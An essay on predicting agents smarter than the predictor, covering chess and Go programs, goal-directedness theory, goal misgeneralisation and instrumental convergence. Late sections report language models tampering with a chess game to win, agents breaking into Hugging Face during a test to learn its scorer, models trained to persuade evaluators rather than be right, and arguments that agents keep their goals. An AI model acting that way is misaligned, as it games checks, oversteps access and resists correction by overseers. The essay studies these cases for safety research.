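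So far the strong player always finds the better move, but a real program may have a fault. Suppose the predictor thinks there is a 1% chance that a fault makes the program choose at random among its thirty legal moves. The program then makes a move that he thought it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of making if it was working properly. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault rises from 1% to 25%. If he had given the move a 1 in 10,000 chance, the probability would rise to 77%. A very strange move can therefore be evidence of a fault as well as of skill he can't see, so he needs to know how reliable the program is before he takes the move as a sign that he will lose.

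### AlphaGo's strange moves

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game, which it won. Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), reported that several of AlphaGo's moves in that game surprised the expert commentators.

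The game fits Yudkowsky's claim but supports it only weakly. One professional commentator thought Lee lost because of mistakes he made in overtime. The 1 in 10,000 figure is also about human players, and someone predicting AlphaGo's moves would have expected some that people don't make.

After this game, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that anyone who thinks X is the best move and sees AlphaGo play Y should conclude that X was worse than they thought or that Y was better, not that AlphaGo made a mistake. He compared looking for AlphaGo's mistakes to looking for profitable patterns in share prices by eye. He posted the essay during the third game, which AlphaGo also won.

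In the fourth game, Lee played a brilliant 78th move, to which Google also gave a probability of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning was still around 70% at that point, and fell sharply only at about move 87. The Verge reported that commentators wondered whether AlphaGo's baffling moves in this game were errors or an unusual strategy that would eventually work. AlphaGo lost points with strange moves towards the end, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, and resigned.

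Yudkowsky added a note conceding that this game had at least partly invalidated his essay. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its apparently stupid moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few really were stupid. He kept the rule for chess programs, which had been far stronger than any human for years. In the fifth game AlphaGo made another apparent mistake and won anyway. Hassabis left open whether the move was a mistake or a good new idea, and the win doesn't settle the question, since a strong player can recover from an error.

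### What Kasparov made of Deep Blue

A more famous story about a surprising move comes from the first game of Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue. Kasparov was winning when Deep Blue, on its 44th move, put a rook on d1. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, explained the move to Foo (2014) in the radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. The program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but at the last second it switched to a much worse one, and the team soon resigned. Campbell said a bug had made the program play a random move.

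In a radio essay, Boyd quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who had interviewed Campbell for a book, as arguing that Kasparov took the move for "a sign of superior intelligence". *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, gives the same account of his reaction and says that the move was "allegedly" the result of a bug.

The evidence for this reaction is thin. Campbell had only heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night analysing the move. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on his later play. Friedel, who had been on Kasparov's team, reprinted a 1997 analysis in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (2014) and invited readers to judge Silver's version for themselves.

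If Kasparov did see great depth in the move, his inference was poor, because Deep Blue was losing whatever it played and he had good reason to be sure of that. When a predictor confidently rates every move close to zero, an odd move is unlikely to be much better than it looks, so a fault becomes a more likely explanation.

Some accounts link the bug to the wrong move. Finley, writing for *Wired*, linked it to a sophisticated move in the second game that had made Kasparov suspect a human was helping the machine. Deep Blue could have won pawns with its queen but moved a bishop to e4, which shut down Kasparov's counterplay. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) attributes the move to ordinary calculation. Deep Blue spent about fifteen minutes on it instead of the usual three, and found that its original choice would have given Kasparov too much in return for the pawns.

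Later in the same game, Deep Blue moved its king to the wrong square, which gave Kasparov the chance to force a draw by checking the king indefinitely. He didn't see it, and resigned. Schaeffer and Plaat say the drawing line was slightly too long for Deep Blue's search to find. Campbell thinks Kasparov overestimated the program and assumed it couldn't have made a mistake that allowed a draw. Greengard disagreed with Campbell about the rook move but gave much the same explanation for the missed draw. He said Kasparov might have tried for the draw against a human opponent, but gave the computer the benefit of the doubt. Deep Blue won the match by 3½ to 2½. If Kasparov had found the draw and the other games had gone the same way, the match would have been tied.

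## How this differs from predicting a thermostat or a falling ball

You can't predict how a pinball will bounce between the bumpers, but you know it will end up in the hole at the bottom. A reader raised this case in response to Yudkowsky's essay on Kasparov and Mr. G, and asked whether gravity should count as a genius too. Another reader, Richard Kennaway, similarly said that he couldn't predict when his thermostat would switch the heating on, but could predict that the room would be at 20°C, and he saw nothing strange in that. If these cases work in the same way as the chess forecast, the term "Vingean uncertainty" describes something very ordinary.

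### The pinball

A board with ten rows of pegs can stand in for the pinball machine. At each row, the ball is equally likely to go left or right, and either way it drops to the next row. It can take 1,024 paths, each with a probability of about 0.1%, and all of them end in the tray at the bottom. The predictor's certainty that the ball will reach the tray follows from his beliefs about the bounces. If he also thinks the ball has a 1% chance of getting stuck at each row, those beliefs imply that it has about a 90% chance of reaching the tray, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90.

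A reply in the same discussion points out that the predictor can work out where the ball will end from his probabilities for the individual bounces. To work out who will win the chess game, he needs to know that Kasparov is trying to win, in addition to having probabilities for Kasparov's moves. RYK, which draws its moves from those probabilities, plays far worse than Kasparov. But if a board chose left or right by drawing from the predictor's forecast of the bounces, the ball would reach the tray exactly as often as before.

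Another, less convincing reply was that water never flows uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later, as a chess player gives up a queen in order to win. Water in a siphon climbs before it falls and, as a further reader objected, superfluids can do something similar. Liquid helium creeps up the inside of a cup and runs down the outside. A better answer is that a physicist can explain each stage of the climb from the conditions at that moment, without mentioning where the liquid will end up.

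### The thermostat

Kennaway's objection is harder to answer. He argued that thermostats, drivers and chess champions all do whatever works at each moment to reach a fixed result. Nobody can predict their actions, because those depend on unforeseeable circumstances such as the weather, the traffic or the opponent's replies. But anyone who knows that such a system is in place can predict the result.

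A simple model shows how much the thermostat has in common with Kasparov. Suppose that each hour is either windy or calm, with equal probability, and that a room loses one degree in a windy hour and none in a calm one. An hour of heating adds one degree. The thermostat checks the temperature at the start of each hour and turns the heating on for that hour if the room is below 20°C. If the room starts at 20°C, it ends every hour at either 19°C or 20°C. The heating comes on in exactly the hours that follow a windy one, so to someone who knows nothing about the wind, its pattern is as unpredictable as a series of coin tosses.

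If an hourly coin toss controlled the heating instead of the thermostat, the predictor would still give the heating a probability of 1/2 of being on in each hour, but after four days the temperature would have a standard deviation of about seven degrees. (A real room would drift less, because a hot room loses heat faster.) The thermostat is therefore more like the insider at the door with the ten switches than the pinball, because its actions are correlated with something the predictor doesn't know.

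Kennaway also disputed Yudkowsky's claim that people usually make ordinary predictions, such as where a planet will be, by running a model forward step by step. He replied that astronomers can calculate the shape and timing of an orbit, correct it for the pull of other bodies, and find a planet's position at a distant date without calculating the positions in between. This is a fair correction, but the same method would also give the planet's position on any earlier day along the way. The thermostat's owner has no such method for predicting what happens in the intervening hours, and Kasparov's opponent has none for predicting his moves.

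The thermostat's owner knows its rule and lacks only information about the wind. With a log of the wind, he could work out exactly when the heating was on. The weak chess player already sees the whole board, so no such log would help him. His forecasts of the moves and the result also conflict, whereas the thermostat owner's forecasts of the heating and the temperature are consistent, because the temperature also depends on the wind.

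The owner can also prove his forecast of the outcome. As long as the wind never cools the room by more than one degree an hour, the temperature cannot fall below 19°C. If a storm cooled the room by two degrees an hour, he could also work out that it would get steadily colder. Nobody can derive Kasparov's victory from a rule like this. Kennaway admitted that people know exactly how a thermostat chooses its actions and almost nothing about how Kasparov does, but he called this "merely ignorance, not mysteriousness" and relied on Kasparov's record.

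We can often predict a system's result without predicting its actions, even when the system has no intelligence. Most of what seemed odd about the airport example is equally true of a thermostat. The remaining puzzle concerns only a predictor who has all the relevant facts and cannot work out what follows from them, but trusts someone else to have done so.

### Fixed ends and varying paths

William James described the difference between a determined person and an object such as a falling ball in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where he compared Romeo's desire for Juliet with the attraction of iron filings to a magnet. With nothing in the way, both move in a straight line. The filings never go round a card placed over the magnet and just press against it, but if someone builds a wall between the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds another way. With Romeo, James wrote, "it is the end which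 is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

James's second example is a frog at the bottom of a jar of water. Air bubbles rise from the bottom, and if someone holds an upturned jar of water over them, they stay trapped beneath it. The frog also swims upwards for air, but when it meets the upturned jar it searches until it finds a way down and round the rim. Changing the conditions changes where the bubbles end up, but it only changes the route the frog takes to reach the air.

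James treated pursuing future ends and choosing means to them as the mark of a mind, although he knew that this test produced awkward cases. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter has cut off that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists inferred that the frog's spinal cord acts with a purpose. James reported their reasoning without endorsing it, and elsewhere compared the precision of such movements to a jumping-jack's. Since a frog with no brain can vary its means, an observer can't conclude from this behavior that the frog is clever, let alone cleverer than the observer.

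The thermostat passes part of James's test. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer and the room stays warm. If someone turns off the gas, the thermostat has nothing else to try, whereas a cold person would put on a coat or go next door. The difference lies in how many kinds of obstacle each can get past. (Shakespeare's Romeo, incidentally, climbs the wall but dies because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead. Anyone who predicts success from a person's goal is also assuming that the person knows what is going on.)

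*The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) describes how to use a fixed goal to predict behaviour. It divides any adapted thing, such as a clock, an animal or a business, into an inner environment (its own parts and organisation) and an outer environment (its surroundings). Someone who knows the goal and the surroundings can often predict behaviour with very few assumptions about the inner environment. For example, a traveller who sees Arctic snow can guess that many of the animals there will be white, knowing only that they hunt one another by sight and that natural selection has adapted them.

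Simon also mentions a profit-maximising firm that has to pay a sales tax. Suppose it is the only seller of a product that costs £20 to make, and it can sell 100 − p units at a price of £p. Its profit is (p − 20)(100 − p), which is highest when p is 60. A tax of £10 a unit raises its cost to £30 and the best price to £65. An economist can predict the £5 rise without knowing anything about the firm's managers or how they set prices.

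An economist can forecast a firm's actions because she can solve the firm's problem herself. In an essay on economics, Simon wrote that once we know the goals, the surroundings alone determine what rational behaviour will be. In chess, the rules and the position determine which moves are best, but a weak player can't find those moves, so reasoning from goals and surroundings gives him only a vague forecast of what a stronger agent will play. He can still predict that the agent will get what it wants if it is good enough to solve the problem.

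Simon wrote that a system's inner properties "show through" when its surroundings are too taxing. Drivers can treat a bridge as just a flat surface until an overload reveals what it is made of. Deep Blue's missed draw against Kasparov exposed the limits of its search in the same way. Simon also thought that researchers knew too little about the problems facing game-playing programs to predict accurately how well a program would do without running it. So even forecasting an outcome may require experiments.

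### The Martian and the telephone call

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the same method from the predictor's side in *True Believers* (1981), which distinguishes three strategies for prediction. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the make-up and assumes the thing will behave as designed, as people do when they rely on an alarm clock. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts it will act to get what it wants.

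The last step fails against a champion because the predictor doesn't know what a rational agent would do in that position. Dennett observed that the strategy still helps in chess, since usually only about half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit. He counted its neglect of detail as a strength. We can't use it to predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but we may be able to predict with great confidence which side he will take.

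The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection about Martians who know physics so well that they can predict people particle by particle. Dennett took it up by imagining one of them in a predicting contest with a human. They both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. This success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only after calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including the braking at a junction five miles away that prevents a crash.

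The human is unsure of Mr Gardner's route because she doesn't know where he is. He needn't be better than she is at driving or buying wine, so her uncertainty is not Vingean. The contest does show that a forecast of the outcome that takes little computation can match one that takes an enormous amount, and that the predictor who makes it may know far less about the steps.

Nozick's objection was about whether people really have beliefs. Dennett had said that a believer is anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. But someone could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett excluded the lectern because this description adds no predictive power. As *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains, that answer seems to make belief depend on the observer, because people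 need the intentional stance to predict people and the Martians don't.

Dennett replied that the Martians would miss "something perfectly objective". A stockbroker who orders 500 shares in General Motors could have dialled with different finger movements or spoken in a different tone, with the same effect on the market. A Martian who predicted only the actual movements would not know this. Dennett admitted that his contest has a flaw, since a Martian who bets against a human being is already treating that person as having beliefs and wants.

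### Measuring a result in bits

On Dennett's view, the intentional stance works better for some things than for others, which raises the question of how to measure the pattern it picks out. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed asking how unlikely a result as good as the actual one would be if nobody were trying to get it. Rank all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. If there are N equally likely outcomes, and n of them are at least as good as the one that happened, then

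optimisation power = log₂(N/n) bits.

More generally, it is −log₂ P, where P is the chance of an outcome at least that good without any optimisation.

Only one of the 1,024 settings of the door's ten switches opens the lock, so opening it takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Suppose instead that the agent wants to get as many switches right as possible. Eleven settings have at least nine correct switches, so an agent that gets nine right scores log₂(1,024/11), or about 6.5 bits. An agent that gets eight right scores about 4.2 bits.

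The score describes a single result, so a coin-flipper who opens the door by luck also scores 10 bits. A comment under the essay suggests averaging over the results an agent tends to produce. If only opening the door counts, the insider averages 10 bits, an agent that sets each switch correctly 90% of the time averages 3.5, and the coin-flipper averages about 0.01. The average is more useful for prediction because it indicates what the agent will probably do next time.

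Another commenter asked whether the number measures difficulty. Suppose the task is to write ten million binary digits with no two neighbours the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code could produce one. Far more sequences of that length would play as a pleasant song, so writing a song scores fewer bits, yet it seems much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task would be harder for someone who could only try random sequences and learn whether each worked. It seems easy to us because we immediately see the short program. He accepted that the number doesn't measure how impressed a person should be.

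The score also depends on the default, meaning what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of such proposals, allows the default to be either what we expect if we don't act or what we expect from some standard action. If the pinball table's hole takes up a thousandth of its area and the default is that the ball is equally likely to stop anywhere, reaching the hole scores about 10 bits. If the default is an ordinary sloping table with nobody playing, the ball would have reached the hole anyway, so the score is zero.

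Yudkowsky had a separate rule for when to speak of optimisation. We should do so only if knowing what the agent wants and how powerful it is shortens our description of what happens, and no simpler description does as well. For example, we can describe a coin that always lands heads without saying that it wants to. Similarly, someone who knows that a thermostat turns the heating on below 20°C gains nothing by adding that it wants the room warm, though someone who doesn't know how it works may gain something. Yudkowsky therefore called this a rule about knowledge, and he noted that a powerful enough mind might describe human brains as moving parts without needing to mention what people want.

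### Returning to the target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a large set of starting states, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target states, even if disturbed on the way. He wanted a definition that did not begin with an agent and its preferences. The system includes both the thing that does the work and the thing it works on. A team of builders and their materials is an example, because if somebody knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it up again in the morning.

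Flint's definition also covers a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly making small corrections to a guess. If someone changes the guess from 1.3 to 3 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. But with the program he gives, a guess of −1 leads to −1.414, and a guess of 30 makes the numbers grow without limit, so his claim that this works for any number isn't quite right. These exceptions do fit his general point that a system reaches its target only from within a limited basin of attraction.

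Two billiard balls and a satellite don't qualify. If someone moves one of the balls while they are rolling, the balls come to rest somewhere else, and a satellite that gets a push stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because it keeps water in the bottle but can't bring back any that has escaped.

A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies as an optimising system, and presumably a pinball does too. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A barrier across the slope stops the ball, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over. The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways, because a small change to its program might destroy it or make it carry the ball to the top.

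This puts James's filings and Romeo on a single scale, with the thermostat between them. It also suggests a way to check an outcome forecast. Someone who thinks Kasparov will beat a beginner should still think so after removing one of Kasparov's pawns, although nearly every later move may change. But the scale ranks systems by the obstacles they can overcome, and a system can rank high without being hard to predict. A reliable machine with a known program might overcome hundreds of obstacles in ways its designer could list in advance.

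### Agency that disappears on inspection

In 2022, Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, made the observer's ignorance part of his definition of *Vingean agency*. In his description, Bob, the observer, believes that Alice, the agent, knows everything he knows and perhaps more, and that her actions will be at least as effective as the best plan he can think of. He may not share her goals. He can't predict what she will do, so he can narrow down his expectations only by working out which results are good or bad for her.

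Bob has little use for a separate list of Alice's beliefs. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that the cheese she wants is on the left, and he is sure that she knows where it is. Then he also thinks there is a 50% chance that she believes it is on the left, so on average his estimate of her opinion matches his own. If she turns left, he can conclude that the cheese is probably there. A reader replied that even a very intelligent agent may lack evidence that Bob has. This is a good reason to track beliefs in most real cases. If Bob saw somebody move the cheese while Alice was out of the room, he should expect her to go to the wrong place.

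If Bob becomes more able than Alice and can work out everything she will do, her Vingean agency disappears. Demski therefore thinks of a spectrum that runs from agents who know everything the observer knows and more, to agents the observer can predict completely. He suggests that Yudkowsky's optimisation power arguably belongs at the first end and Flint's definition at the second, since Flint's observer can follow the whole system. People can also choose to ignore details they could take into account. Demski understands how ants find the food in his house, but he usually saves effort by assuming they just find it.

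One reader didn't see why the vanishing was a problem, since every abstraction becomes unnecessary to someone who can calculate all the details. We can use Archimedes' principle and the densities of the gases to predict that a helium balloon will rise. With enough computing power we could get the same answer by following every molecule, but nobody thinks this makes density a suspect idea. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had made a related point in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). He wrote that concepts such as belief have meaning only in approximate theories, and that a "Socratic inquisition" demanding a definition for every possible state of the world will destroy them without good reason.

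Demski answered that his worry was about the best-developed theory of agency, expected utility theory, in which an agent has probabilities and values and picks the action with the best average result. The theory's main theorems assume an observer who already knows every choice the agent would make, including choices it will never face, and derive probabilities and values that fit those choices. Demski complained that the theory makes no empirical predictions and doesn't connect agency with optimisation. The lectern illustrates the first complaint, because anyone can invent values that fit whatever it does. He suspected that the connection was missing because the theory leaves out the observer's uncertainty. He compared this to trying to relate a balloon's temperature to its atoms without using uncertainty, which physicists need to make sense of entropy.

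This answer is reasonable, but it explains why the observer's uncertainty might matter to a theory of agency without showing that agency consists in that uncertainty. Unlike density, Vingean agency also depends on what the observer knows, which the balloon example hides. Someone who knows where every molecule is would still calculate the same density for the balloon as everyone else. Someone who can work out all of Deep Blue's moves in advance has no Vingean uncertainty about it, even though Deep Blue still wins as many games and would still win most of them if its opponents played differently.

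## What must be known about the agent's goal

Anyone who predicts that a strong agent will succeed has to say what it will succeed at. If they are wrong about its goal, the agent's ability is no reason to expect the prediction to come true, because the agent will be just as good at bringing about something else. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained with a reward of 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent became good at getting there. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

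This is *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal its trainers didn't intend. The researchers counted it separately from capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck.

Suppose a predictor is 80% sure that the agent's goal is the coin, and thinks its goal might otherwise be the end of the level. He also believes that it achieves its goal 95% of the time. In the training levels, he expects it to reach the coin 95% of the time whichever goal it has, so a thousand successes there may make him surer of its ability but won't change the 80%. In a level with the coin on a side ledge, he should give it only about a 76% chance of getting the coin (0.8 × 0.95), ignoring the chance that it gets the coin by accident. If the agent's success rate rose to 99%, his forecast would rise only to about 79%. A predictor who never thought of the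 second goal would say 99%, and he would nearly always be wrong if the agent's goal is the end of the level.

Later work supports this reading of the failure. In a game from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a mouse has to find some cheese. Some of the trained mice did well when the cheese was in the corner but badly when it was elsewhere. The researchers scored these mice again for reaching the corner, which had never itself earned a reward in training. The pattern of scores suggested that the mice were still capable and were heading for the corner.

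The CoinRun failure is fairly easy to fix. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to fetch them from anywhere in the level. But someone must first suspect that the coin's position matters, and the agent may give no warning. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This improved the agents' results, but those that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had already made mistakes. The internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all.

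### Where a predictor learns the goal

Kasparov's opponent learns his goal partly from the rules of chess, which define a win. But the rules don't establish that a player wants to win. A father playing his six-year-old, for example, may be trying to lose. Kasparov's career leaves little doubt that he wants to win.

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written the criterion by which it compared positions. People who train an agent know less about its goal, because they choose the rewards but not what the agent learns from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from *goal misspecification*, in which the goal people give a system poorly represents the one they have in mind. In one experiment it describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right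 more often. A predictor might have foreseen this by considering what the feedback rewarded. In CoinRun, the reward really was for reaching the coin, so a predictor who relied on it would have been misled about the agent's goal.

A predictor may also rely on the agent's instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested whether language models trading stocks kept to the goal they had been given. Newer models consistently did so in the original version of the test, but many still drifted when the preceding context pushed them towards another goal. Instructions are therefore better evidence about an agent's early actions than about much later ones.

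Another way to learn the agent's goal is to ask it, if it answers honestly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train an AI system to report what it believes. In their example, the system answers questions about the weather, and its trainers can measure temperature and rainfall but not sunshine. An honest system and one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would accept can score equally well in training and then give different answers about sunshine. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. Such a strategy could still have a good chance of working, and the proof covers questions about the system's surroundings, not its goals. But answers about its goals seem no easier to check.

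The remaining evidence about the agent's goal is its past behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites earlier work for the claim that experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The experimenter must be able to observe everything relevant and design new environments for the agent, and the agent must pursue its goal perfectly in all of them. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

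### What past behaviour leaves open

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict its decision in a new situation, because he doesn't know what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* calculates how much he can infer about what the agent will do after its environment changes, under assumptions that mostly favour him. The agent acts as if it has a model of what causes what, and chooses whatever has the highest average utility according to that model. The observer can measure the utility, which lies between 0 and 1, and has data on the results of every available decision. The agent is also *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where he watched it before the change.

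The paper's example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In the training data, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of them recover with A and half of them with B. Among the other 60%, a third recover whichever treatment they get. The system will now treat people who also take a second drug, which gives everybody good blood pressure. If its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover, which treatment will it choose?

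The system can't tell from the data whether A is better, even though A has never failed a patient with good blood pressure. The 60% whose blood pressure would otherwise be poor may differ from the rest in ways that also affect how they respond to treatment. The data don't show how they would do with good blood pressure, so the system could believe that anything from none to all of them would recover. It could therefore expect A to cure between 40% and 100% of all patients, and B between 20% and 80%. Its estimate of A's advantage could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points.

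The paper gives two models of the disease that fit the training data equally well. Under the first, treatment A would cure 80% of the new patients and treatment B 20%. Under the second, A would cure 40% and B 80%. The observer can't tell which model the system has learned, so he can't rule out either treatment.

He can rule out B only if the worst case for A is better than the best case for B. If z stands for good blood pressure and Y = 1 for recovery, the condition is

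P_A(z, Y = 1) > P_B(z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_B(z),

where the subscript shows which treatment the patients received. Suppose a share p of the training patients had good blood pressure, with the same recovery rates as before. The worst case for A is then p, and the best case for B is p/2 + (1 − p), so the observer can rule out B once p exceeds two thirds. As p falls towards zero, the possible range widens until it allows anything. This is roughly the position of someone trying to predict the CoinRun agent, which had never met a coin in the middle of a level.

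The condition is exact for a change of this kind, because whenever it fails, some model fits the data and makes B the better choice. If the system knows that something about the patients has changed but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. Observing the system in several environments can narrow the range. The range widens if the system's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong, to between −55 and +88 points in the paper's illustration.

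So far the observer has known the system's goal. The paper also considers a system that has learned its own standard of health, which only partly matches the measured one. If at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the measure are also healthy by the system's standard, A's advantage could be anywhere from −64 to +82 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the two standards are related, it could be anywhere from −100 to +100, so he has learned nothing from watching.

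Even when the observer knows the system's goal, some of its beliefs remain hidden from him. The paper calls a decision fair if the system believes that a patient would have done equally well had they belonged to another group, such as the other sex. Any observed behaviour is compatible with this belief, so the observer can never conclude that the system intends to be unfair. He also can't conclude that it is close to fair.

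All of this uncertainty comes from missing evidence about what the agent believes and wants, so it would remain even if the observer were as clever as the agent.

### A goal stated loosely

In 2025, researchers at Palisade Research told language models to beat a strong chess program, and some of the models tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay it. Yudkowsky's novice was sure that a chess program would not upset the board, but he couldn't have been sure that these models would not tamper with the game. "Win" describes a class of final positions, and a player can reach some of them without making good moves.

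In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the break-in. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they judged that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

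Someone told only that the agents wanted to pass the test would have had their goal roughly right, but would probably have expected them to work on the questions. To predict how they would treat other people's computers, he also needed to know whether they cared about staying within the rules. Adding "by legal moves" or "without breaking into anything" to the description of the goal makes the forecast more useful only if the agent really has that narrower goal.

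### What the 1998 critics thought they could predict

Vinge's critics wanted to know what people could predict about superhuman minds without knowing their goals. In the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised, Bostrom proposed replacing one unknown future with a short list of possible ones. He argued that because people would build the first superintelligence, it would probably have values that influential people held at the time. Each plausible value has what Bostrom called an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Once a superintelligence with a given value was in charge, the world would move towards the matching attractor.

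This forecast describes an outcome without specifying the agent's goal, and it shows how much such forecasts depend on knowing the goal. Bostrom admitted that even someone who knew the value might not be able to work out its attractor. Someone who knew that the value was pleasure, for example, might not know what a universe with the most pleasure in it would look like. Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless somebody made a serious mistake. CoinRun suggests that the mistake can be easy to make, since the agent there learned the wrong goal even though nobody wrote down the wrong reward.

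Bostrom suggested that economic reasoning would predict some of what competing superintelligences do, which requires less knowledge of their goals. An economist doesn't need to know what the owners of competing firms will do with their profits to expect the firms to avoid overpaying for materials. But Bostrom suspected there might not be several superintelligences to compete.

Nielsen thought that predicting only required giving some futures more probability than others, as people did before the 1996 American presidential election, when they could be fairly sure that Clinton would beat Dole. One way to do this is to find out what no agent can do, which probably includes sending signals faster than light. In 1982, physicists showed from quantum mechanics that no machine can copy unknown quantum states, using facts known since the 1920s. Some computing problems also provably have no efficient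 solution on an ordinary computer. Such limits apply whatever the agent wants, but they leave an enormous range of possible futures, and Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about social or political institutions.

Hanson was more hopeful about social science. He thought one mind's ability to understand another depends less on which is smarter than on whether the first can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds in general. He explained goldfish's poor understanding of people this way. He also thought that economics and the sciences of mind already supported some conclusions. For example, research on economic growth showed little sign of a simple link between people's intelligence and the rate of growth. Vinge thought people could not foresee events past a certain point, but Hanson expected only the usual uncertainty about the future. However, the economic evidence comes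 from human beings, so a forecaster has to decide which of its regularities depend on specifically human traits.

### Do most goals share subgoals?

Arbital's article on Vingean uncertainty describes someone who finds a giant alien machine and has no idea what it is for. The machine contains pipes, apparently made of hard metal so that they keep their shape, and superconducting cables, which carry electricity efficiently. The finder could reasonably infer that the builders were very intelligent and that the machine needs to move energy around. Nearly anything one might want a machine to do takes energy.

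Bostrom's thesis of *instrumental convergence* holds that some things would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. If he is right, a predictor can forecast some of an agent's intermediate aims while knowing nothing about its final goal.

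The claim that something would help an agent is different from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad makes this distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Gallow illustrates it with his own case in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take.

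Gallow then tests the second claim mathematically. He imagines an ideally rational superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. Each complete way the world could go gets a number for how much she wants it. The numbers are drawn independently, each from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either action in any single choice between two.

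With three or more actions, Sia is slightly biased towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose that the first action leads to one certain result, while the second and third each lead to one of two results with equal probability, and that all five results are different. Sia's value for an uncertain action is the average of the values of its two results, and averages are less often extreme. If the values of the results are normally distributed, she picks the certain action about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. Gallow sees no reason why this bias should favour gaining resources or self-improvement, and becoming smarter might even make Sia's own future choices harder to foresee.

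When choices come one after another, he finds two more biases. The first is towards options that leave Sia more choices later. Suppose she is offered five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first only if she wants it more than all the others, so if the strengths of her five desires come from the same distribution, she waits 80% of the time. The second bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose that with her present desires she could choose between a and b, but with new ones she would certainly choose a. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two results, while changing them gives her a third, a with altered desires, so she prefers to keep them two times in three.

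An agent that prefers more choices may still risk its survival. Gallow gives Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so a Sia with random desires is more likely to play. Of the five items on Bostrom's list, Gallow finds a general bias only towards keeping one's goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even that, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

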